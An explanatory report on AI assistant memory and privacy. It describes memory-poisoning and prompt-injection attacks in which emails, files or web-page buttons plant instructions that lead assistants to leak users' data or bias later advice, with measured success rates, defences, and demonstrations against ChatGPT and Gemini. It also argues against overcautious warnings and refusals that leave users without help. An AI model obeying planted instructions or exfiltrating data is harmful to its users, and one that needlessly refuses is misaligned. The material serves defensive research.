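The paper's headline success rates of up to 85–100% combine the highest result for GPT-5-mini (85%) with the highest for Gemini (100%). The researchers tested GPT-5 with attacks they had refined for GPT-5-mini and reused unchanged. An attacker who tailored the emails to GPT-5 would probably do better.

The explicit list resembles ChatGPT's original saved memories, and the attack worked against it much less often with the OpenAI models than with Gemini. Even so, at a 5% success rate, an attacker would get about 50 victims for every 1,000 similar users whose assistants read the email.

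The success rate didn't fall steadily as the number of harmless sessions grew, so waiting does little to protect the user. But the order of those sessions mattered a great deal. The researchers shuffled the 100 conversations 20 times for two of the designs. With the running history, every attack succeeded in 14 of the 20 orders, while the success rate was much lower in the other six. A success rate measured with only one order therefore depends heavily on chance.

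### What the defences cost

Piet and colleagues tested four defences and measured how many ordinary tasks the assistant could still complete. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with searchable transcripts, where all four defences were possible. Task completion is averaged over seven kinds of task, such as remembering what the user said or reading an email and replying to it.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed | Main loss |
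|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | Recalling the assistant's earlier answers |
| Save nothing from sessions that open the inbox | 5% | 71% | Remembering what emails said |
| Limit the length of each memory | 30% | 89% | Detail in longer memories |
| Block sending after contact with untrusted text | 0% | 71% | Reading an email and then replying |

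Saving only the user's messages seems to be the best compromise here, but it reduced success on tasks that relied on the assistant's previous answers from 95% to 25% on Gemini and from 100% to zero on GPT-5-mini. The illustrator could remind the assistant of her income, but it might no longer have the payment plan it drew up for her.

This defence also doesn't suit an explicit list, because the assistant decides what to write there. The researchers told it to save only what the user had said, but found this instruction too unreliable to count as a defence.

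Limiting the length of memories was the weakest defence. On Gemini with the explicit list, the attack still succeeded 85% of the time, the same as with no defence.

Of the four defenses, only blocking the assistant from sending anything has a mathematical guarantee. Once the assistant opens the inbox or retrieves a memory from an earlier untrusted session, the software marks the current session as untrusted and blocks every tool that sends email. The assistant then can't send the illustrator's income to the attacker, but it also can't read a message from the tax office and answer it unless she steps in. The guarantee covers only theft, so a false entry could still remain in memory and distort the advice she receives.

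The average also understates this loss, because an assistant can complete 71% of tasks and still fail every time at one the user needs daily. Someone who mainly wants help understanding incoming mail might barely notice the restriction, but someone who delegates replies would probably turn it off.

### Email attacks on personal agents

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested these attacks in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (July 2026), using a working mail server and software that people can install as a personal agent. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved a false memory, gave the user no sign of it and later behaved as the attacker wanted. The false memories concerned matters such as health, money and computer security.

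The attack was tested on 56 cases that hadn't been used to develop it. It succeeded in 87.5% of them when an OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.4 checked email on a schedule, without a user watching, and in 75.0% when the user asked the agent to check the inbox. On an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded in 71.4% of cases with scheduled checks and 48.2% with requested ones.

These results seem at odds with Claude's resistance in *Hidden in Memory*, but the tasks differed. Zhang and colleagues planted false facts and preferences, while Claude's lowest rate in the earlier test was for entries meant to control its actions. They also trained a model to write the attack emails. Simpler, handwritten attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, so a casual attacker would have found it much harder.

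The way the researchers chose cases also raised the success rate. They started with 200 false memories, inserted each directly into an agent running GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that changed its behaviour as intended. Suppose that an attacker had to choose from all 200, and that the 92 rejected memories would never have worked. The 87.5% success rate on GPT-5.4 would then fall to about 47%:

0.875 × 108/200 ≈ 0.47

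The experiment also began with the email already in the inbox, so no spam filter could have stopped it. Zhang and colleagues reply that mail filters check whether a sender is authorised, not whether an agent should turn the contents into a lasting memory. A message from a hacked account might pass those checks. The researchers also didn't follow the agents over weeks of use, when memory software might merge, rewrite or discard the false entry.

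Asking the agent to report what it had checked and done cut the attack's success rate from 75.0% to 1.8% on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases. The attack usually failed because the agent's reply revealed it, so the user would have to notice and remove the false entry. On the agent running Sonnet 4.6, the success rate fell only from 48.2% to 23.2%.

In September 2026, Huang, Zhang and Jia tested two agent programs, OpenClaw and Claude Code, in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*. They planted instructions in documents and images, intending to make the agent leak information during later work with email, calendars, shared documents or forms.

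| Program | Instruction saved | Information leaked in a later session |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 73.7% | 55.5% |
| Claude Code | 66.9% | 81.7% |

The second column appears to cover only tests in which memory was already poisoned, which would explain why Claude Code leaked information more often than it saved the instruction. If so, multiplying the columns gives an overall success rate of about 41% for OpenClaw and 55% for Claude Code. Huang and colleagues ran both programs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the results provide little evidence of how Anthropic's models would behave in Claude Code.

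### How realistic the tests are

An attack may work well on an empty memory but badly on one that someone has used for months. The dispute over this began with MINJA, an attack introduced in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025). In MINJA, an ordinary user of an agent whose memory several people share sends the agent messages that create false records, which affect its answers to other users. The false records entered memory more than 95% of the time and generally changed the later answer more than 70% of the time.

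Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, used MINJA to try to make an agent that searches medical records return another patient's data. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on a small Llama model. When the memory started with six genuine entries, two of them about the patient in question, the success rate fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama.

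The genuine memories mostly displaced the false records when the GPT-4o-mini agent searched for relevant material. The Llama agent still accepted the false records but followed the correct examples. The test was small, with one pair of patients and older models, and the agent found memories by comparing spelling, which most current assistants don't do. It still shows that testing an agent with an empty memory can greatly exaggerate the danger.

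Trojan Hippo's survival through 100 sessions only partly answers this criticism, because those sessions avoided the sensitive subjects that would trigger the attack and so probably added few memories that would compete with the planted instruction. The illustrator's assistant might already have dozens of entries about her tax. Depending on the memory design, these might crowd out a false entry, but they couldn't if the assistant reads every entry each time.

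*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier attacks on other grounds. Some work only if the attacker can open the memory store or log in as the user. Others need the agent to save the same text hundreds of times, which deduplication software would prevent. Some researchers tested only agents they had built themselves. These objections apply less to the 2026 studies described above, where the attacker controls only outside content. *MemPoison* (2026) also found that poisoning worked across several memory systems and many models.

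Attackers in these studies still had advantages that a real one might lack. Piet and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the assistant works, which suits a test of defences but is less suited to predicting how many people will become victims.

The usual measure, the attack success rate, can also make a defence look better than it is. *Utility Under Attack* points out that this rate can't distinguish a memory that resisted an attack from one that the attack made useless. It also doesn't measure how much a defence harms performance when nobody is attacking. An assistant that never retrieved any memories would score perfectly, so Piet and colleagues' measurements of performance on ordinary tasks are valuable.

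### Poisoning attempts in everyday use

The clearest evidence of memory poisoning outside the laboratory comes from marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

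Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 real companies in fields including finance, health and legal services, and one was a security vendor. Ready-made tools for adding the buttons were freely available.

The method is hard for an assistant to detect because the instruction arrives in the user's own message box. The illustrator would have clicked the button, and the request would have appeared to come from her. If she later asked which accountant to use, she might get a recommendation that an accountancy firm had planted weeks before.

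Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many assistants saved the instructions or changed their recommendations. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. The report's stories of a company choosing the wrong supplier and a business losing its savings are hypothetical.

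Marketing also differs from theft because a company seeking recommendations only needs to influence what the assistant says, while a thief needs it to send data out. The theft attacks described in this section were carried out by researchers, not criminals. The marketing attempts show that outsiders have a motive to write to the memory of other people's assistants, and tools to try it, but they aren't evidence of how often anyone has stolen a disclosure this way.

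### Demonstrations and patches

In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that attackers could use ChatGPT's memory to steal users' conversations. He had first shown that outside content could plant false memories. Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity* quotes a press account in which ChatGPT's memory falsely recorded that a user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix. According to TechSpot, OpenAI closed his original report because it considered the problem a safety issue, not a security one.

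Rehberger then built a version that stole data. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how a planted memory made the ChatGPT Mac app continuously send out what the user typed and what ChatGPT replied, including in future chats. OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024, as reported in The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024).

The fix closed the route the data left by. Rehberger said that untrusted content could still cause problems, and later evidence supports him. When Pulipaka and colleagues tried the attacks they had selected on ChatGPT's website in 2026, nearly all of them still planted a false memory. Without a way to send data out, such a memory can't reveal the illustrator's income to an attacker, but it can still affect the advice she gets about that income.

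Rehberger also demonstrated an attack on Gemini's long-term memory, which the press reported in February 2025. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a later attack on ChatGPT, in which a malicious file shared by the user planted instructions in memory. ChatGPT then leaked data before answering each of the user's questions. Piet and colleagues say companies have mostly patched the flaws behind such demonstrations soon after they surfaced, but that general statement doesn't establish whether Google or OpenAI closed every route these two attacks used.

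A patch that stops an assistant from saving new instructions from web pages may also leave old ones in memory. Microsoft and TechRadar advise users to look through their saved memories, and Microsoft recommends deleting any they don't recognise. This works best when the product shows every entry. ChatGPT's memory summary can leave things out, so the illustrator might check it carefully and still miss a planted entry.

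## What an assistant should do when a user overshares

Users can't always check what an assistant has remembered, so its first response to a sensitive detail matters a lot. The illustrator's password and diagnosis reach the provider's servers before the assistant starts to reply, and the reply can't undo that. But it can affect where the details go next, what else she reveals and whether she changes the password.

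The assistant has six main options. It can:

- use the detail silently, so that it shapes the answer without appearing in it
- avoid repeating the detail, both in the reply and in anything it writes for the user
- ask for less, by requesting only what the task needs, in the least specific form that works
- warn the user about a risk
- suggest redaction, which means removing or disguising the detail before the text goes any further
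- decline to use the detail, or to do the part of the task that depends on it

A warning, a redaction or a refusal interrupts the user, so it needs a stronger reason than a response that doesn't. Repeating a detail the user has shared puts another copy in the log and may expose it to others, since people often forward an assistant's replies. It can also lead the user to disclose more, as Kaneko and colleagues found when assistants mentioned facts they had remembered.

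### Matching the response to the disclosure

| What the user discloses | Sensible default |
|---|---|
| A password or card number | Don't use or repeat it. Warn once and explain what to do. |
| A detail the task needs | Use it without comment. Check with the user before sending it to anyone else. |
| A detail the task doesn't need | Leave it out and don't ask about it. |
| Another person's secret | Help, but don't ask who the person is or repeat more than the answer needs. |
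| Signs that someone is in danger | Deal with the danger first and leave privacy advice for later. |

An assistant is justified in interrupting when a user shares a password, because the user can fix the problem by changing it. The assistant should decline the password but still help with the task. The illustrator offered her bank login so that the assistant could find her income, but the login would also reveal her other transactions and might allow new payments. She can read the total from her statements instead. It is less clear whether to interrupt over a card number, because replacing a card is a nuisance and one copy in a chat log may not justify it. The assistant could suggest deleting the chat and watching for unfamiliar payments.

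Warning users about details the task needs is usually unhelpful. It's more useful for the assistant to consider whether less precise details would do. The tax office needs the illustrator's exact income, but she could get advice on monthly saving by giving a range.

The assistant should be stricter when it's about to pass a detail to someone else. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells the assistant to consider whether the recipient is trustworthy and whether the disclosure is within the scope of the user's request. In one example, a user asks the assistant to analyse customer feedback with an outside service and post a summary on a public blog. A good response proposes removing identifying details, checking how the service handles data and showing the user a draft, while a bad one sends and publishes everything immediately.

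An assistant should usually not comment on personal details that the task doesn't need. If the illustrator asks for help with a tax letter and mentions that her husband has moved out, a warning about oversharing would repeat the fact and might embarrass her. But if she says that she can't stop thinking about the separation, she may want to talk about that instead of the letter.

OpenAI's rules on other people's information depend on where it comes from. The assistant shouldn't look up a mayor's personal phone number, even if it's available online, but it should turn an alumni directory that a user uploads into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the information, and tells the assistant to assume they have permission to share it. This is a good argument about what the user might do with the spreadsheet, but it doesn't address the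 new copy the provider now holds, which the alumni probably never agreed to.

Refusing to discuss other people would still be worse. Someone whose friend has talked about suicide can't get advice on how to help without revealing it. The assistant can give that advice without learning the friend's name. In other cases, the secret is incidental to the question. A user might share a group chat to ask whether one friend sounds annoyed, and another friend in the chat might mention a miscarriage. The assistant doesn't need to mention the miscarriage in its answer.

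When someone may be in danger, the assistant has to notice indirect signs. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The assistant should express concern and suggest a crisis line rather than recommend a hardware store. OpenAI also warns against overstepping. If a user is worried about a stranger outside their home, the assistant should explain how to get help but shouldn't announce that it is contacting the police. It also shouldn't promise secrecy to someone who threatens violence, because the provider may refer the threat to the police.

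### What OpenAI's rules leave open

These examples come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise two later revisions but do not describe either as adding a rule about oversharing. The December 2025 revision added principles for users aged 13 to 17. When there is a credible risk, the assistant should encourage them to involve parents, guardians or other trusted adults, and it should refuse to help them conceal harm. A teenager's disclosure may therefore lead to different advice from an adult's.

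The October 2025 section on privacy covers requests for information about people, and the section on privileged information covers what the assistant passes on. Neither covers what to do when users volunteer more about themselves than necessary, so an assistant could follow both and still ask the illustrator about her marriage.

The rules also do little to stop an operator from collecting information through questions. The assistant must protect private content from unauthorised recipients, but an operator may receive the conversation anyway. The assistant should refuse if the operator reveals an illegal purpose, but a careful fraudster would just tell it to take an interest in the user's job, family and daily routine. OpenAI says its usage policies prohibit scams and that it mainly deals with such misuse outside the model's behaviour. That makes sense, since one conversation may not contain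 enough evidence to identify a malicious operator.

The mental health guidance could even encourage disclosure. It tells the assistant to acknowledge users' feelings and explore what they are experiencing, and never to change the subject or end the conversation. This is reasonable for someone who wants to talk, but it could lead the assistant to ask someone panicking about a tax deadline a series of sympathetic questions that have nothing to do with the letter. Operators and users can override this section, but not the sections on privacy and privileged information.

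Written rules are also weak evidence of what a model will do. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described the Spec as partly a target and said it wasn't a claim that the models already followed it perfectly.

### Answering "Is this chat private?"

An assistant that says yes gives the user false reassurance. A flat no is also misleading, because friends and strangers can't normally read a personal chat. A better answer would explain who might be able to read it and what the assistant doesn't know:

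> This chat isn't completely private. Other people can't normally see it unless they can get into your account or device, but the company that provides this service stores it, and some staff may be able to read it. A court could also order the company to hand it over. If you're using another company's app, that company may have its own copy, and I can't check. You can still tell me what's happening, and you can leave out names and anything else I don't need.

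The assistant should admit what it doesn't know. OpenAI notes that a model running inside another company's product can't tell how its messages relate to what the user sees. The model may also have no access to the user's settings or the operator's logs.

Operators can make honesty harder by telling the assistant to keep its instructions confidential. Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant shouldn't quietly follow hidden instructions in a way that misleads the user, unless those instructions are explicitly marked as confidential. The assistant should refuse rather than lie where it can, and may lie only as a last resort. In theory, an operator that keeps every message could mark that fact as confidential. The assistant could comply without misleading anyone by saying that it can't confirm who keeps a copy and that the user should assume someone does.

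In August 2026 OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". It is unclear from the published summary whether the section covers questions about privacy, where it would naturally apply.

### Tests of warnings and redaction tools

Software can stop a message before it is sent, which an assistant's reply can't do. Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) tested such a tool in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, using an imitation of ChatGPT's interface, with replies written by GPT-4o. A panel appeared when users tried to send a name, email address, phone number, physical address, US social security number or date of birth. Users could replace the detail with a label such as "[Phone number]", make it more general, swap it for a false one or send the message unchanged.

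Ten computer science students at an American university used the chatbot in two sessions, one to four days apart. Their tasks included summarising text, searching contracts and drafting emails. The researchers provided documents containing personal details and didn't tell the students that the study was about privacy. In the first session, without the panel, eight of the ten showed no sign of considering privacy and disclosed most of the details. In the second session, with the panel, the students withheld or disguised most of them.

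In a survey before the first session, all ten students said that they could protect sensitive information by leaving it out, so ignorance doesn't fully explain their behavior in that session. Only three mentioned disguising individual details, but all ten mentioned it in another survey at least a week after the second session. The panel's written explanations probably contributed little to this change, since only two students opened them and only one read any. This suggests that people respond better to a button that fixes a problem than to a written explanation of it.

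The study can't show how much of the change the panel caused, because the panel always came in the second session, when students had already done similar tasks and might have guessed the study's purpose. The students were also handling details the researchers had supplied rather than describing their own illness. They appear to be the same ten students as in the researchers' earlier paper on privacy panels, so the two papers probably don't provide independent evidence.

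Designers can learn from some of the problems students had. Three initially thought the panel had already disguised the details it listed. Someone who makes this mistake could send those details undisguised, believing they were protected. Two students found the repeated interruptions tedious at times, and one of them didn't consider names much of a privacy risk.

The panel also wouldn't have appeared for the illustrator's opening message, because income, illnesses and passwords weren't among the six kinds of information that triggered it. Adding passwords would be fairly easy, but deciding whether an illness belongs in a message requires understanding the task. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues suggest that future tools could analyse the task and advise users on what to share.

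The tool Rescriber (2025) helps users find and remove sensitive content in their prompts, and its users felt they had learned from it. Clear shows users relevant privacy policies and risks, while Casper automatically disguises identifying details and flags sensitive topics. Users of such tools like being able to change many details at once, but some struggle to understand abstraction (making a detail more general).

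That difficulty matters because generalising is often the most useful change. Wang, Taft and colleagues found that it hid personal attributes better than paraphrasing did. Yet in the survey after the panel study, only two students mentioned generalising, while nine mentioned removing details and seven mentioned giving false ones. An assistant could generalise for the user by writing "a serious illness" in a draft instead of the specific diagnosis, although the original message would still be in the log.

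### How often warnings would appear

Warnings work only if people read them, and people may stop reading if most of them seem pointless. Zaman and Hoque's audit of ChatGPT conversations provides a way to estimate how often health warnings would appear. It found health disclosures in 38,165 of 179,057 conversations and classed 6,532 conversations as high or extreme risk. With one warning per conversation, the rates per 1,000 conversations would be:

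Every health disclosure: 1,000 × 38,165/179,057 ≈ 213

High or extreme risk only: 1,000 × 6,532/179,057 ≈ 36

Both rates are shares of all conversations. Someone who misread the audit's 3.62% high-risk rate as a share of the health conversations would expect only about eight warnings per 1,000 conversations overall.

Warning only about high-risk disclosures would therefore remove about five-sixths of the interruptions. About 142 of the 213 warnings would concern low-risk details, such as someone's diet or age. The burden would also vary between groups:

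| Group | Warnings per 1,000 conversations: any health disclosure | High or extreme risk only |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 213 | 36 |
| Women | 269 | 41 |
| Men | 182 | 34 |
| Users in Brazil | 331 | 55 |
| Users in Pakistan | 181 | 32 |

The median user in the audit had 75 conversations in total. If those conversations were typical, that user would have seen about 16 warnings under the broad rule and three under the narrow one. But conversations averaged about six user messages, so a tool that checked every message could interrupt far more often. The audit also can't show how many warnings it takes before people start ignoring them.

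A more serious problem with the narrow rule is what it counts as high risk. The audit gave its highest risk score to patient identifiers and stigmatised conditions, including mental illness, HIV and substance use. The names of hospitals, clinics and doctors came next. Physical symptoms were only a moderate risk, so the illustrator's MS might not trigger a warning. Someone asking for help with an addiction would get a warning, even though they can't ask the question without mentioning the addiction.

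It might be better to warn people only about details they can remove. Most people asking about a treatment could leave out the clinic's name and still get a good answer. In about 18 of every 1,000 conversations, the main disclosure was where someone received care, and in about four it was a direct identifier such as a patient number. A rule covering only these would produce about 22 warnings per 1,000 conversations, and none for the 17 or so conversations that were mainly about stigmatised conditions.

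The estimates depend on a model that read whole conversations after they had ended, whereas a live tool would have to judge each message as it came. When the researchers checked the model's work, its errors came from borderline cases between moderate and high risk, which is where the narrow rule would start issuing warnings.

### The case for not discouraging disclosure

Some people who confide in an assistant have nobody else to tell. *A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) cites figures of about one mental health professional per 100,000 people in low-income regions, compared with 60 in high-income countries. Even in richer countries, people face long waits and high costs. Zaman and Hoque describe free chatbots serving as "digital doctors" where clinics are overcrowded, doctors are scarce and treatment is expensive. They suggest that poor access to care helps explain the higher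 rate of risky disclosures in Brazil, though they didn't test this. If they're right, the people who would see the most warnings are also among those with the fewest other sources of care.

Other people can reach a clinician but can't yet face one. Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 people in the UK with mental health conditions who had used language models for support. They valued immediate responses, control over how quickly they disclosed things, and a lack of judgement. A student in the panel study described typing out fears that would be hard to share even with a close friend. A warning that appears just after someone admits to an addiction for the first time could feel like the judgement they were trying to avoid.

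Users may also have health benefits to lose. Purohit and Heuer cite a controlled trial in which Woebot, an older chatbot with mostly prepared replies, reduced symptoms of depression over two weeks. Another study they cite found that AI companions relieved loneliness as effectively as conversations with people.

A warning from the assistant achieves little after the user has sent the message. The user can't take back the diagnosis, and the chance that a stranger will ever misuse it may be small, but the user needs help now. The possibility of rare but serious harm is a good reason to take security seriously, but warnings can also cause such harm by stopping people from seeking help. Suppose a service has 100 million conversations a day with the audit's high-risk rate, and warnings make one in a hundred users in the high-risk conversations give up. The warnings would cut short about 36,000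 conversations a day.

This is a strong argument against frequent warnings, but a weaker one against restraint in general. Purohit and Heuer's participants had all used language models for support, so people who had tried them and found them useless might give a different account. The participants found the models helpful for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness, but inadequate for trauma or suicidal thoughts. They also often took steps to protect their privacy, so some people clearly want both to confide in an assistant and to limit what it learns.

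An assistant can support both aims by staying warm and not asking questions it doesn't need to ask. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song et al., 2026) provides some indirect evidence that this could work. For four weeks, 54 people received daily messages encouraging them to exercise. Each day they wrote a short reflection and received a single reply. Participants found replies written by a language model more helpful than fixed templates, and interviews with nine of them suggested that they liked having their own words acknowledged, which the replies did without a follow-up conversation. The study was about exercise, and most participants were young adults connected to a university, so the result may not apply to someone describing abuse or addiction.

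Kaneko and colleagues found in their simulation that restraint needn't make replies less helpful. For example, an assistant can say "that sounds exhausting" without asking "who else is at home?"

Some questions are necessary, though. A person who feels dizzy when standing up may need to say what medicines they take, and an assistant that avoided asking could give dangerous advice. The assistant can explain why it is asking, and ask for the names of the medicines without asking for the diagnosis. When someone wants emotional support, an open question such as "do you want to say more?" may help. The assistant should let them decide what to reveal, instead of asking about their family, job and finances in turn.

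Neither the interviews nor the panel study measured whether privacy warnings stop distressed people from seeking help. Until someone does, the safest default is probably to respond to a health disclosure without a warning, unless the user asks about privacy or is about to send the information to someone else. A warning about sharing a password seems much less likely to stop someone from seeking help, because few people need to discuss their password to get it.

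### Two replies to the illustrator

The illustrator's first message asked for a letter to the tax office, but it also included her diagnosis and her bank login. Here is a poor reply:

> I'm so sorry. MS on top of a tax bill must be exhausting. You can tell me anything, because this is just between us. Is anyone at home able to help? Have you had money problems before? I'll sign in to your bank with the password you gave me and check your income. Then I'll write to the tax office and explain that you were diagnosed with MS in March, that you've been too tired to do your accounts and that you're panicking.

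The sympathy is fine, but the promise of secrecy is false. The questions about her home and past finances invite her to disclose details that aren't necessary for the letter. Signing in to her bank would give the assistant far more access than it needs to confirm one figure. The tax office would also learn from the letter the name of her illness, the month of her diagnosis and her state of mind, when a general reason might be enough.

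A reply that refused to continue until she removed her medical information would also be poor. She would still have no letter, and the provider would still have the original message. This reply is better:

> I'm sorry, that's a lot to deal with at once. I suggest changing your bank password as soon as you can, because this chat may keep a copy. I haven't used it and don't need it. Here's a letter you can send:
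>
> "I have missed the deadline for my tax bill because a serious illness has delayed my accounts. I estimate that my income last year was about 61,000. Please could you give me until [date] to complete my accounts and arrange payment?"
>
> You can add the date, your name and your tax reference after you've copied the letter. I've kept the medical reason general, but you can add more if you think it will help. You may also want to delete this chat when you've finished.

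The password warning comes first because she might copy the letter and close the chat without reading any further. It gives her something to do and doesn't blame her. The assistant includes her income because the letter needs it, but mentions her illness only in general terms. She can still name the illness, which might matter if the tax office gives more time to people with certain conditions.

The assistant doesn't warn her about mentioning MS, since she can't take that back and may already feel vulnerable. Its suggestion to delete the chat covers the diagnosis without singling it out, although she may need to delete any saved memory separately. The blanks in the letter keep her name and tax reference out of the conversation. The assistant acknowledges that she is having a hard time but asks no questions, so she can take the letter and leave, or say more.

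## What providers should set by default

The model can keep the illustrator's diagnosis out of her letter with a careful reply, but it can't control how long the provider stores the chat or whether the provider uses it to choose advertisements. The provider decides both through its default settings, which few people change, as Malki and colleagues found when they asked about opting out of training.

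### Whether memory starts switched on

Memory is on by default for individual Claude users and off for business accounts, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Google also turned on Gemini's memory of past chats by default, according to its *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* (2025). Popular Science reports that ChatGPT's memory is on by default too, although OpenAI's help page describes the controls without stating the default. Meta AI remembers certain things from one-to-one chats, and people can delete them at any time, according to Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025).

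The best argument for asking first is that people can't foresee how an assistant will use what it remembers. When the illustrator signs up, she has told the assistant nothing and has no reason to expect it to mention her MS in a client pitch. A delete button helps only after she has noticed the problem.

If memory were off by default, many people who would benefit from it would never find the setting. Replies were much less coherent without memory in Kaneko and colleagues' simulation. A provider could instead ask users after the first few chats whether they want memory on, and show them the entries it proposes to save. Users would learn more about the feature from an entry like "Freelance illustrator, behind on tax" than from a general description of personalisation.

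### Consent for sensitive memories

Claude doesn't save information about sensitive subjects such as health, ethnicity, religion or politics to memory unless the user turns on a separate setting. With the setting on, a notice appears each time Claude saves such information, and turning the setting off removes the sensitive entries, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks.

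The other companies commit to less. OpenAI relies on having trained ChatGPT not to save health details unprompted, but Zaman and Hoque found entries about depression and addiction treatment anyway. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats whenever Memory is on, and suggests a temporary chat for anything the user doesn't want remembered. That requires people to recognise that a conversation will be sensitive before it starts, but the illustrator thought she was asking for a tax letter. Meta explains how to delete a remembered detail but describes no separate consent for sensitive ones.

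Anthropic's default is the best of the four, because a wrongly remembered illness can do much more harm than a forgotten one. It mainly burdens people with disabilities or long-term illnesses, who have to explain themselves again in each chat. They can turn the setting on, but it appears to cover every sensitive subject at once, so someone who wants Claude to remember a gluten allergy also lets it save their religion. Letting people choose by subject would fix this.

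The rule about sensitive subjects covers only what enters memory, but on paid plans Claude can also search old chats by default. If the illustrator asked Claude to pick up where they left off with her tax, a search could retrieve her diagnosis from the original conversation.

### Where a memory came from

ChatGPT may list sources below a reply that drew on personal information, such as a past chat or a connected email. OpenAI warns that the list may omit some factors that shaped the reply. Claude links to the original chats when it refers to them. Gemini users can ask whether a reply used their past chats (9to5Google, 2026), but the answer comes from the same model that may have misused the information. Meta AI lists the details it remembers so that users can delete them. As the companies describe them, none of these features shows the origin and date of every stored fact.

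Such labels would help most against memory poisoning. "Prefers Acme tax software" looks like any other preference, but if its label reads "saved on 3 March from a web page you asked me to summarise", the illustrator can see that she never said it. Piet and colleagues point out that some memory designs give users no way to inspect stored entries, so a hostile one could stay indefinitely. A date would also help users spot outdated entries, such as a cough from last winter.

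Labels would barely reduce the assistant's usefulness, but they are harder to produce than they sound. A summary built from 50 chats has no single source, so the provider would have to track where each statement in it came from. Labels can also partly undo a deletion, for example if the illustrator deletes a chat about her separation but a surviving memory is still marked with that chat's title.

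### How long the provider keeps chats

Gemini deletes a user's activity after 18 months unless they choose three months, 36 months or no limit. ChatGPT keeps an ordinary conversation until the user deletes it. For Claude, the period depends partly on the training setting. DeleteMe, which sells privacy services, reports that Anthropic de-identifies the data it may keep for up to five years when training is on. Meta says it keeps voice transcripts from its Quest headsets for up to one year, but that limit may not apply to typed chats elsewhere.

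Automatic deletion limits what a thief or a court can obtain, even when the user forgets to delete old chats. Someone who starts 40 chats a month would have 720 in storage under an 18-month limit and 120 under a three-month one. But some people use their chats as an archive, and the illustrator might want this year's letter when her next tax bill arrives. A three-month default with a button for keeping a particular chat would suit most people better than keeping everything for 18 months.

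### Training and advertising

All four companies use at least some consumer chats to train their models. OpenAI and Anthropic give users a setting that stops this for new chats. Google trains on activity saved while its Keep activity setting is on, which is the default for adults. Google says that turning it off also disconnects Gemini from Gmail, Calendar, Drive and several other services, so a user who objects only to training must give up some of the assistant's most useful features. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to improve its products.

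Google already uses an opt-in default for some data. It uses recordings from Gemini's voice feature to improve its services only if the user agrees, but it uses transcripts of those conversations while Keep activity is on. Recordings justify some extra care because a voice can identify someone, but the transcript would still contain the illustrator's diagnosis.

With an opt-in default, companies would lose most of this data if people were as slow to opt in as they are to opt out. Models might then improve more slowly, especially for languages and problems that paid testers rarely cover. This is a fair argument for asking people clearly and perhaps offering something in return, but it doesn't justify tying the choice to whether the assistant can read their email.

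The companies differ more on advertising. Google doesn't use Gemini chats to show advertisements and promises to tell users clearly if that changes. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of advertising. OpenAI chooses some advertisements by the topic of the conversation. Since December 2025, a chat with Meta AI about hiking may lead to advertisements for hiking boots (Meta, 2025). Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* records the matching change in Facebook's policy.

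Meta does not use conversations about health, religion, sexual orientation, political views and a few other subjects to target ads. The exclusion is worthwhile, but an ordinary subject can still point to a sensitive one. An advertiser could guess that someone who asks about cooling vests and shower stools has an illness, even if they never name one. If advertising were opt-in, providers would not have to decide which subjects are safe. But opt-in advertising would also reduce the income that pays for free access, and people who can't afford a subscription would suffer most if free services got worse.

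### Sending data after reading untrusted text

Google lets users decide how often Gemini must ask before it acts, with options from "Don't allow" to "Always allow". It warns that Gemini may unexpectedly share data with third parties and tells users to supervise it closely. The memory pages from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta state no default for an assistant that has just read a stranger's email and is about to send one.

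Permission that lasts for a whole chat is risky because the situation can change after the user grants it. A user might allow her assistant to send email, then ask it to summarise her inbox. If the inbox contains a hostile message, the attacker could exploit the same permission. A safer default would cancel standing permissions once the assistant has read untrusted text, then show her the recipient and the full message before anything is sent.

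A complete block is stronger, but Piet and colleagues found that it stops the assistant from reading an email and then replying. Asking for approval would allow such tasks, but it would interrupt people, who may learn to approve requests without reading them. The provider could reduce the interruptions by not asking about messages to the user's own address.

### Temporary chats and deletion

A temporary chat stays out of the user's history and doesn't add to memory, but ChatGPT can still use existing memories in it unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the chat begins. Saving a temporary chat turns it into an ordinary chat.

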